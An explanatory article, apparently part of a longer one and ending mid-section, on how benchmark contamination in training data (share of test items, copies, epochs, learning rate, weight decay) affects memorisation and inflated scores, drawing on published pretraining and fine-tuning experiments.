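# How the share of test items, the number of epochs and the learning rate affect memorisation of benchmark data in fine-tuning

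## What is a dose of contaminated data, and how is memorisation measured?

Benchmark contamination means that a benchmark's test items, or close equivalents, are in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and people use a model's score on it to estimate how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind. A model that has trained on the questions can answer some of them from memory, so its score can rise without a matching gain in ability. The size of the rise depends on the dose, which combines how much test material was in the training data, how often the model trained on each item, and how much each training step changed the model's weights.

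### Fine-tuning, batches and learning rates

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of mostly web text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. These examples usually come from several sources, and the combined set is called the training mixture. Someone who collects coding exercises from the web to fine-tune a programming assistant may well pick up benchmark problems too.

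At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes how badly the model predicts their tokens (the loss), and shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 100 steps. Pretraining batches are far larger. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one step of OLMo-1B, a small open model, covers about 4 million tokens. A single test item is therefore a much larger share of a fine-tuning batch than of a pretraining batch.

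The learning rate, η, scales how far each step moves the parameters. Under AdamW, a widely used update rule, the parameters θ change at step t as follows:

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) θ_{t−1} − η_t ĝ_t

Here ĝ_t is the gradient (the direction of change computed from the batch) after smoothing and rescaling, and λ is the weight decay, a small constant that pulls the parameters towards zero. The learning rate η has a subscript because it usually follows a schedule, with a short warm-up and then a long decline. In *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of models for research on memorisation, the rate falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004, so a test item near the end of the run changes the parameters at about a tenth of the peak rate. How much this affects memorisation is not well settled, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the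 influence of training settings among the open questions.

Fine-tuning may change all the parameters or only a few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a width of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Some papers use "contaminated data" to mean corrupted or mislabelled examples, so their contamination percentages don't measure the share of leaked test items. For example, in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 small models on sets in which 25% to 100% of the examples had reversed, irrelevant or counterfactual answers.

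### The variables that make up a dose

Suppose 200 items of a 1,000-item benchmark leak into a fine-tuning set, with two copies of each. The set holds 10,000 examples in all, and the developer trains for three epochs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share: the fraction of the training mixture that consists of test items | 400 / 10,000 = 4% |
| c | Leaked fraction: the fraction of the benchmark's test items that appear in the training data | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
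| r | Copies: how many times one test item appears in the training set | 2 |
| E | Epochs: the number of full passes over the training set | 3 |
| k = r × E | Exposures: how many times the model trains on one test item | 6 |
| η | Learning rate | chosen separately |

It is easy to confuse p and c because both are percentages that describe how much contamination there is, but p is a share of the training set and c is a share of the benchmark. Either can change while the other stays the same. If the same 400 places are filled with 400 different items, one copy each, p is still 4%, but c doubles to 40% and k drops to 3. If they are filled with 20 items at 20 copies each, c is 2% and k is 60. If the original 400 examples are kept and the training set grows to a million, p falls to 0.04% while c and k don't change.

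Published figures for large corpora are usually values of c. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) gives the percentage of each benchmark that counts as contaminated, along with an estimate of the resulting performance gain. For the Pile, an open text collection, that percentage is around 50% or higher for four of 13 benchmarks. The corresponding p would be very small. Bordt and colleagues calculate that inserting 10,000 benchmark questions once into 15.5 billion training tokens takes about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of the data. Mistaking a c of 50% for a p of 50% could therefore overstate p by four orders of magnitude.

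The value of p depends on whether we count examples or tokens. If each of the 400 leaked examples above runs to 500 tokens and the other 9,600 average 100, then p is 4% in examples and 17% in tokens. Parts of a mixture may also repeat at different rates. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary web text mixed with documents about invented events, which made up 5% of every batch on average. That share was the same whether the set of invented documents was large or small, so the model went through a small set more often. In such a case E has to count passes over the part of interest, and a fixed p does not determine k.

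The dose also depends on what counts as a copy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example an exact duplicate if it contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate shares the item's logical core but words it differently, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, so c is 100% there if semantic duplicates count as copies.

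### Measuring the response

The most familiar measure is the accuracy gap. A researcher can compare the same model's accuracy on seen and held-out items, or compare the accuracy of a contaminated model and a clean one on the same items. In one pretraining experiment by Bordt and colleagues, a model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49.2% of held-out questions and 64.8% of those that had appeared four times in its training data, a gap of 15.6 percentage points.

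The gap between seen and held-out items can differ greatly from the inflation of the whole benchmark score. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 with LoRA on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and held-out halves, so the gap was close to zero even though the whole score was inflated by about 20 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact duplicates of half the items raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the held-out half, which gives a gap of 5 points and an overall inflation of 9.

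A gain on unseen items is not memorisation of particular items. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Accuracy on their related benchmark for MuSR stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores 28% on it and guessing would give about 24%. Stronger evidence is that fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR barely changed MuSR accuracy. The gap between seen and held-out items therefore isolates memory for particular items, and judging whether a reported score is too high also requires a comparison with a clean model.

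Loss is a finer measure than accuracy. For a text x of T tokens it is the average surprise per token:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ ln P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If contamination lowers the loss on an item from 2.0 to 1.7, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 5.5. A low loss alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because any competent model can predict some text easily. The evidence is the difference in loss between seen and held-out items, or between a contaminated and a clean model.

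Verbatim extraction is a stricter test. The researcher prompts the model with the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Wei and colleagues gave their models the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 100 tokens the models generated with the original. Looser variants accept a continuation within some edit distance of the original.

All of these are attempts to get at one underlying quantity, the difference that training on an item makes to performance on that item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it directly:

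mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

S is a random subset of the available data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is a performance measure such as the fraction of tokens the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over models that trained on x and the second over models that did not. Averaging is needed because chance differences between two training runs would hide the effect of a single example. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. They used news articles, web pages and Wikipedia entries, but the same definition applies to benchmark items.

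The ordinary seen/held-out gap estimates the average of mem(x) over the benchmark from a single model if a researcher assigns items to the two groups at random and training on one item does not affect performance on another. The second condition does not hold for the MuSR result.

### Why a model can shift on one measure and not on another

Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a two-choice question a log-probability of −12 and the wrong option −10. If training on the item raises the correct option to −10.5, the loss improves but the model still picks the wrong answer. Verbatim extraction is a stricter test still, because every token must be correct. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 95% will reproduce a 50-token passage in about 8% of random samples, rising to about 60% if the probability per token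 is 99%.

In experiments, contamination affected loss at fewer copies than it affected verbatim extraction or accuracy. In the larger of the *Hubble* models, Wikipedia passages with four copies in the pretraining data had a measurably lower loss, but verbatim extraction showed a difference only from 16 copies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on web text plus varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A single copy lowered the loss on the test set below what their fitted curves predict for unlimited training on clean text, while accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about ten copies.

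The opposite pattern also occurs. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned on terse outlines of their invented events, the training loss fell almost to zero, yet accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the events improved less than with any other version of the material. The form of the test also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted some items of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, into the training data as multiple-choice questions and then tested them as fill-in sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of copies increased. On one test of metaphors, Wei and colleagues' clean models already scored above 96%, which left accuracy little room to rise, so loss was the more informative measure. A report of "no memorisation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

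### One run with many doses, or one run per dose

Researchers vary the dose using two main designs. In the single-run design, different items get different numbers of copies within one training set. Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven benchmarks, held out 10,000 of them, and inserted other groups between 4 and 144 times. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned items to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. One run then covers the whole range, which saves considerable compute. Training Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours, and six separate runs would have taken about 45,700.

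In the separate-run design, researchers train a separate model for each dose. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for each model size, with doses of up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They describe the single-run alternative as "cheaper but messier". Their design prevents high-dose items from influencing low-dose ones, but the compute required limited them to models of up to 344 million parameters.

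The designs also differ in what they vary. Within a single run, p is the same for all items and only r differs between the groups. Across separate runs, r and p rise together. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy makes up 0.02% of the training data and a hundred copies make up 2%. A stronger response at a hundred copies could therefore reflect the repetition, the share, or both.

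Near-duplicate test items are the main weakness of the single-run design. Bordt and colleagues found them in all the common benchmarks they examined. For example, two items in PiQA, a test of physical common sense, ask how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If one is in the 144-copy group and the other is in the held-out group, the model has in effect trained heavily on the held-out item. Held-out accuracy then rises, the gap shrinks, and the experiment understates memorisation. Near-duplicates split between dose groups similarly flatten the curve. They also affect counterfactual memorisation, because models that never trained on an item may have trained on a near-duplicate of it. Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

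*Hubble* contains a clear case of interference between test items. Many items of ELLie, a test of how models understand sentences with omitted words, share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These items passed the duplicate check and ended up in different dose groups. The contaminated models then scored above 50% on items with zero copies, where the clean models scored near zero, and Wei and colleagues judged the test unusable for studying how a larger corpus dilutes memorisation. They had checked for interference by training three further models, each with only one kind of inserted material (copyrighted text, private data or test sets), and found no sign of it. But that comparison could only detect interference between kinds of material, not between items of the same test.

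Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing spelling, which eliminated 7,386 of PiQA's 16,113 questions. On held-out questions, a heavily contaminated model then scored 42.2% and a clean one 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the gaps they report are sound. It is less clear that the result would hold for larger models, because Bordt and colleagues note that small models make less use of related information, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 carried a great deal over from one half of MuSR to the other.

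### Dose-response

The term "dose-response" comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where it describes how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. Here the dose is k, p or η, and the response is any of the measures above.

A higher benchmark score after fine-tuning on contaminated data does not by itself show memorisation. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, and 56% after fine-tuning on data that contain some of the items, it may have memorised answers, but it may also have learned the answer format or improved at the subject from the clean part of the data. The rise could also be due to chance. In the worked example, with 200 seen and 800 held-out items and accuracy near 50%, the gap in accuracy between seen and held-out items needs to be about 8 points to be distinguishable from sampling error at the usual 95% level. Even with thousands of questions per group, Bordt and colleagues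 found that one exposure often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within their confidence intervals.

A gain that grows with the number of copies is stronger evidence of memorisation than a gain alone, because any other explanation must also predict the increase. If items with 4, 16 and 64 copies in the same run show steadily larger gaps, a better grasp of the format cannot be the reason, because it would help all the groups equally. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the items with more copies were easier to begin with.

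The argument is weaker across separate runs. More copies of a mathematics test also mean more mathematics in the training data, so some of the improvement at higher doses could be real learning. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore changed the problems, either rewording them with the same numbers or keeping the wording and changing the numbers. Accuracy fell to the level of the uncontaminated models at every dose they tested this way.

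## What shape does the response take as exposure rises, and does it fade?

The fullest dose-response curves come from pretraining, because a researcher who trains a model from scratch chooses everything it reads and can insert test items at known rates, from a single copy to thousands. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many of the relevant skills, usually lasts far fewer steps, and often repeats the same examples several times. Bordt and colleagues expect pretraining to differ from fine-tuning on small data sets because a model in pretraining keeps seeing new text and forgets more. Wei and colleagues also note that memorisation develops differently in fine-tuning. Pretraining curves are therefore a guide to the general shape of the response, but not to the number of copies needed for a given effect in fine-tuning.

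### Multiple-choice questions with 4 to 144 copies

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. At random points in this text, they inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, along with the correct answers. The benchmarks cover subjects from school science to pronoun resolution and physical common sense. When testing a model, they counted the option it assigned the highest probability as its answer.

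The table shows results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio follows the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. The figures in brackets are each gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain.

| Parameters | Held-out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.22% | 48.14% (10%) | 56.92% (25%) | 80.70% (67%) | 96.45% (94%) |
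| 350M | 44.72% | 55.69% (20%) | 69.90% (46%) | 89.20% (80%) | 95.50% (92%) |
| 774M | 49.16% | 64.76% (31%) | 81.30% (63%) | 92.95% (86%) | 96.05% (92%) |
| 1.6B | 52.06% | 67.61% (32%) | 82.32% (63%) | 91.85% (83%) | 95.40% (90%) |

Bordt and colleagues say the third group had 36 copies when they describe their method, but 32 when they report the results. The correct number is probably 36, because Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions in *Train Once, Answer All* and listed groups of 4, 12, 36 and 144 copies.

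To get the bracketed figures, divide the gain by the distance from held-out accuracy to 100%:

f = (a_k − a_0) / (100 − a_0)

Here a_k is the accuracy on items with k exposures and a_0 is the accuracy on held-out items. For the 774-million-parameter model at four copies, f is 15.60 / 50.84, or 31%. Raw gains are hard to compare between models because the largest model starts ten points above the smallest and has less room to improve. If a model answers every memorised item correctly and performs at its held-out level on the others, f is the proportion of items it has memorised. Items can be partly memorised, so this is only an approximation.

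The 774-million-parameter model passes one half between 4 and 12 copies, and the 124-million-parameter model between 12 and 36. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the crossings at about 8 and 23 copies (22 if the third group had 32 copies). The smaller model needed about three times as many exposures, even though each copy made up about six times as large a share of its training data. The 1.6-billion-parameter model also crosses near 8 copies, so the advantage of size seems to level off. However, the larger models also trained on more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on 7 billion tokens, the gap at four copies rose from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 for the largest.

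Additional copies bring diminishing returns. For the 774-million-parameter model, the first four copies added an average of 3.9 points each, the next eight 2.1, the next 24 about 0.5, and the last 108 only 0.03. The smallest model's gains were steadier over the same ranges, at 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0 points per copy, before dropping to 0.15. At 144 copies, all four models score between 95% and 97%. A score near the ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies, because 50 copies and 500 could produce almost the same accuracy.

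### How further training weakens the effect

The final score depends on both the number of exposures and how much training follows them. Bordt and colleagues describe how the probability that the model gives to a test item jumps immediately after a training step on that item, then gradually falls as the model trains on other text.

Adding clean text to a run can therefore remove the gap even if the number of copies stays the same. With 12 copies, the 124-million-parameter model's gap rose from 14.7 points at the Chinchilla amount of training text to 18 points at twice that amount, then fell to within the margin of error at 15 times. Extra clean text also lowers the share of test items, and *The Contamination Paradox* (2025) explains the weaker effect by the model's capacity and incentive to memorise.

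To isolate forgetting, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the test items in one stretch of training, between the first and second Chinchilla amounts (2.5 billion tokens each for this model), and then continued training on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still scored higher on every group of inserted items than on the held-out items. After 12.5 billion, they found no difference in accuracy, even for items with 144 copies, and they call the contamination "completely forgotten".

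Experiments on the *Hubble* models also suggest that memorisation fades as training continues without the texts. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied when the inserted texts appeared. If the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. If they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run.

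When Bordt and colleagues grouped questions by their average position in training, the effect was smallest for questions that tended to appear early, as expected, but largest for those whose copies were spread evenly, rather than those that tended to appear late. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because they packed every copy into the final quarter, while the copies in Bordt and colleagues' runs fell at random over the whole run and only happened to cluster somewhat early or late. A model seems to retain an item better when its copies are spaced out and when little training follows them.

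Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained checkpoint of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of each question from four benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 17 points. They then resumed ordinary pretraining for 25,000 steps, or 13% of the training that remained, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was no longer significantly different from the clean level, and about 2 points of inflation remained on the other two. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget, so their forgetting curves were nearly the same after adjusting for size. However, this comparison covers only two models.

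### What weight decay can explain

Part of the forgetting follows from the AdamW update rule, because weight decay gradually shrinks whatever earlier steps contributed to the parameters. If we apply the rule repeatedly from the first step to the last, the final parameters are

θ_T = w_{0,T} θ_0 − Σ w_{t,T} η_t ĝ_t

w_{t,T} = (1 − η_{t+1} λ)(1 − η_{t+2} λ) … (1 − η_T λ)

The final model is a weighted sum of the initial parameters and all the updates, and w_{t,T} is the fraction of the update from step t that is still present at step T. Bordt and colleagues call this the cumulative weight decay. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the fraction is at most e raised to −λ times the sum of the later learning rates. It must therefore fall below a chosen level ε once the number of later steps reaches

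ln(1/ε) / (λ η_avg)

where η_avg is the average learning rate over those steps. With a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, less than 5% of an update remains after about 100,000 steps.

This describes the direct contribution of an update and does not prove that the model forgets the item. An early update changes the model on which all later gradients depend, so its influence can outlast its direct contribution. To test the link between weight decay and forgetting, Bordt and colleagues continued training the contaminated 124-million-parameter model on clean text with four settings of weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster, and in each case the effect of 144 copies faded faster than the cumulative weight decay. They conclude that the formula gives a rough upper limit on how much of an item's effect remains.

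The formula uses only the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay, so it is easy to apply to models that are too expensive to retrain. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 for Llama. Both estimates extend a pattern from one small model to much larger ones, so they are less certain than the direct measurements on OLMo-7B.

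Weight decay is not necessary for forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues set it to zero, the model still forgot much of the contamination, though more slowly. The items with 144 copies kept a statistically significant gap after five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text.

A fine-tuning run can end well before it reaches the upper limit. A set of 10,000 examples with batches of 100 gives 300 steps over three epochs. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, more than 99% of the first update is still directly present in the weights at the end. The model could also forget for other reasons, such as learning from the other examples, but fine-tuning provides much less text for this. OLMo-7B needed roughly 100 billion tokens of further text to lose most of the gain from four copies, while a fine-tuning set of 10,000 short examples may contain only one or two million tokens.

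Forgetting also seems to depend more on new text than on further training steps alone. In a variant of their forgetting experiment, Bordt and colleagues stopped supplying new text after the contaminated stretch and trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The difference in loss between seen and held-out items fell at first, then settled above zero. Fine-tuning over several epochs is closer to this variant than to ordinary pretraining and, unlike the variant, it repeats the test items in every epoch. We should therefore expect less forgetting within a fine-tuning run than the pretraining results might suggest.

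### Is heavy contamination completely forgotten?

The replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk weakens the claim of complete forgetting. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount, and ran ten experiments within that training run. With copies spread over the whole run, the gap was about 1 point at four copies and 19 points at 144. Held-out accuracy was about 55%, so these gaps are roughly 2% and 42% of the maximum possible. The 1.6-billion-parameter model in the original study trained on about a seventh as much text, and its corresponding figures were 32% and 90%. The two models also differ in architecture, data and question format, but the difference in their results is large and in the direction expected from forgetting.

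Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated the test in which all copies appear between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. The effect again faded considerably, but the items with 144 copies still had a statistically significant gap after five further Chinchilla amounts. They write that this agrees with the original study and that such intensive contamination "might not be entirely forgotten". However, the original paper reports no remaining difference in accuracy at that point with the usual weight decay.

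The remaining gap in the replication is not clear evidence of memory either. Items with four copies also had a significant gap, while those with 12 and 36 copies did not. Memory cannot easily explain that pattern. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that some groups of questions were easier than others, which could also affect the group with 144 copies. Interference from the nine other experiments seems less likely, because a separate test found no interactions between them. There is strong evidence that most of the effect fades with enough new text, but only weak evidence on whether the effect of very heavy contamination ever reaches zero.

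### Written solutions with up to 3,162 copies

The MATH benchmark requires a model to write a solution rather than rank a few given answers, as in a multiple-choice test, and the response to contamination looks different. In a paper that has also appeared as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters. They kept the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and replaced clean web text with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set, so the total amount of training for each model size was the same regardless of the number of copies.

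They measured the loss on the reference solutions and the share of problems for which the model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. They also found an error in a widely used evaluation library, because of which the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%. The library's developers have since corrected the error, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable, and a rise between the two could look like contamination.

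Accuracy barely changed with up to about 10 copies, rose sharply around 100, and was nearly perfect at 316 when the model always chose its most probable next token. Multiple-choice accuracy rose with far fewer copies, even in a model of similar size. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model, also trained on about 7 billion tokens, gained 11 points from four copies and 25 from twelve.

The loss responded earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss at each number of copies, R:

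L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R) / C^α(R)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. The other two quantities describe how quickly the loss approaches that floor. The floor fell to 0.035 at 316 copies, but the size of the fall is unclear because the paper gives the floor for clean data as 3.594 in one place and 0.359 in another.

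Nearly all the models with a single copy had a loss below the clean floor, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy can reduce the loss more than unlimited computation on clean data. That is a strong claim to base on five small models, because the fitted floor is extrapolated far beyond their training budgets, which span a factor of about 100. The more modest conclusion, that the loss responds before accuracy, does not need the extrapolation. But Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at up to 10 copies as close to the clean level, so the early change is small compared with what follows.

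At the top of the curve, the copies also make up an unusually large share of the training data. For the largest model, 316 copies are about 6% of all training tokens, and 3,162 copies are 64%. For the smallest model, 100 copies are already about 20%. The sharp rise near 100 copies therefore does not mark a fixed number of exposures needed to memorise a solution.

### Why accuracy has a threshold and loss does not

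The loss falls with every small improvement in the model's predictions, while a written solution, like verbatim extraction, depends on the model producing a long series of tokens correctly. The probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens is e^(−TL), where L is the average loss per token.

If contamination halves the per-token loss on a 200-token solution from 0.4 to 0.2, the probability of an exact reproduction rises from e^(−80) to e^(−40), a difference no test would detect. At a loss of 0.02 the probability is 2%, at 0.005 it is 37%, and at 0.001 it is 82%. A steady decline in loss therefore produces a long period with no visible change in accuracy and then a rapid rise. This calculation assumes that the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Always choosing the most probable token makes exact reproduction easier, since the correct token only has to rank first, but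 the model still has to get every token right.

Multiple-choice items have thresholds too, but the options are short and some items need much less exposure than others to cross their thresholds, so average accuracy rises gradually.

If length explains the late rise on MATH, accuracy should rise earlier on tests with short written answers. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. After one copy of the test data, their models trained on 100 billion tokens were more accurate on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers, and on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Those models have at least 1 billion parameters, so their size may also have contributed.

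### Solution length and sampling temperature

The calculation above treats all the tokens in a solution as equally hard to predict. In practice, a model that has begun to reproduce a memorised text usually finds the later tokens easier, because it has more of the text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of their models the loss at token t follows

L_t ≈ E + A t^(−α)

where E is the level at which the loss settles, A is the size of the part that declines, and α is how fast it declines. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of completing a solution of T tokens:

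P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

If E is clearly above zero, the probability of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length, so the model will almost never complete a long one. If E is close to zero, the probability depends on α. With A = 1 and α = 0.5, the model has about a 2 in 100 million chance of completing 100 tokens. With α = 1.5, it completes 100 tokens 17% of the time and 1,000 tokens 14% of the time. In that case the model becomes more certain faster than errors accumulate, so once it is well into a solution it will probably finish it.

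The formula fits less well late in the solutions for the largest and most contaminated models, where the loss rises again. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach token 800, and those are harder to memorise. The rise therefore comes at least partly from shorter solutions dropping out, and the formula may underestimate the loss on the longest ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the problems by solution length, from 15 to 1,949 tokens, accuracy fell considerably with length, and the decline was exponential at the highest contamination levels in this comparison.

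Accuracy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to the probabilities it has learned. Accuracy was stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by a factor of 40. At higher temperatures the model picks unlikely tokens more often, and in a long memorised solution a single one may be enough to stop it from reproducing the rest.

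Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that sweeping the temperature could help expose contamination. Their results don't show how well this would work, because the clean models already scored close to the minimum and had little accuracy to lose. A useful test would have to distinguish a contaminated model from one that solves the problems by skill, since both make more mistakes at high temperatures.

A more direct check is to reword the problems or change their numbers, which, as described earlier, removed the contaminated models' advantage. Larger models may transfer more from one wording to another. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 points on a benchmark after training on reworded questions. A small model's failure on reworded problems is therefore good evidence about that model, but it does not show that a larger one would have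 to train on the exact text to benefit.

### Clean training can raise or lower the test loss

Schaeffer and colleagues also extended pretraining to as much as 16 times the Chinchilla amount, adding new web text but keeping the number of test-set copies the same. For models trained on few copies, the loss on the test set fell, as usual with more training. For models trained on many copies it rose, because the damage to memorised solutions outweighed the general improvement. The loss began to rise instead of fall at 32 copies for the smallest model, 10 for the next and 1 for the model with 93 million parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the benefit of contamination disappears more readily in larger models. Another possible reason is that larger models memorise more from a few copies and so have more to forget. These runs used no weight decay, which is further evidence that the effect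 of contamination can weaken without it.

Fine-tuning on clean data produced a similar reversal. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on MATH's separate training set. With fewer than 10 copies of the test set in pretraining, fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test set. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above 10 it raised the loss. They conjecture that all the models learned something general about solving such problems, but that the heavily contaminated ones also forgot memorised solutions, which had lowered their test loss more than the new skill did.

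A higher test loss after fine-tuning on relevant clean data could therefore be a sign of earlier contamination, but fine-tuning can also raise the loss by damaging real skills. A lower loss does not rule out contamination either. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a study by Kocyigit (2025) in which fine-tuning on the training set improved test performance in contaminated models, and post-training can also make leaked information resurface. One difference between the studies is that Kocyigit added the test items in a later phase of continued pretraining, while Schaeffer and colleagues spread them through pretraining from the start.

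## Why does the share of test items matter separately from the number of copies?

Two models can train on an item equally often and still memorise it to different degrees, because memorisation also depends on the rest of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 70 million parameters on invented biographies mixed with educational web text. They set the length of each run so that the model saw every biography about 400 times. When biographies made up 80% of the tokens, the model recalled 87% of the facts in them. When they made up 40% of the tokens, it recalled 40% of the facts, and at 20% of the tokens it recalled only 0.5%, barely more than the 0.4% expected from random guessing.

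These are the most systematic experiments on share, but they concern pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and biographies rather than benchmark items.

### A share below which almost nothing sticks

Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. The order and wording of the sentences change every time the biography appears, so the copies are closer to semantic duplicates than to exact ones. To test a fact, Gu and colleagues give the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "'s birthplace is", and check whether it completes the sentence exactly.

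In the main experiment, the 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

| Share of biographies | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per biography (approx.) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 |
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

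Recall stays at the level of guessing up to a share of about 25% and then climbs quickly. The share at which the climb begins is called the critical mixing ratio. Similarly, a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at shares up to 30% and 80% of the facts at 40%.

The number of exposures rises with the share in these runs, so the table alone can't show which of the two is responsible. Gu and colleagues therefore kept the share at 20% and trained for longer. The smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but recall stayed near zero in both.

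They also measured how many training steps, T, the 70-million-parameter model needed to recall 40% of the facts. If only exposures mattered, halving the share would double T, and the number of exposures needed would stay the same. For shares p of 30% or more, the results instead fit the curve

T(p) = A e^(1.51/p)

where A is a constant. Exposures are proportional to pT, so this curve implies that the model needs 3.3 times as many exposures at a share of 40% as at 80%, and almost nine times as many at 30%. At 25%, the actual training time was more than twice what the curve predicts.

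The loss on the biographies also shows the sudden rise, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain it. Gu and colleagues also found it in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using far fewer biographies and shorter runs. They repeated only the 70-million-parameter experiment with different random seeds, so the exact thresholds for the larger models are less certain.

### Deriving the critical share

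Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as the best possible predictor that can store only M bits of information about its training data. Bits used for biographies cannot be used for web text, so reaching the lowest total loss depends on how the model's capacity is divided between the two.

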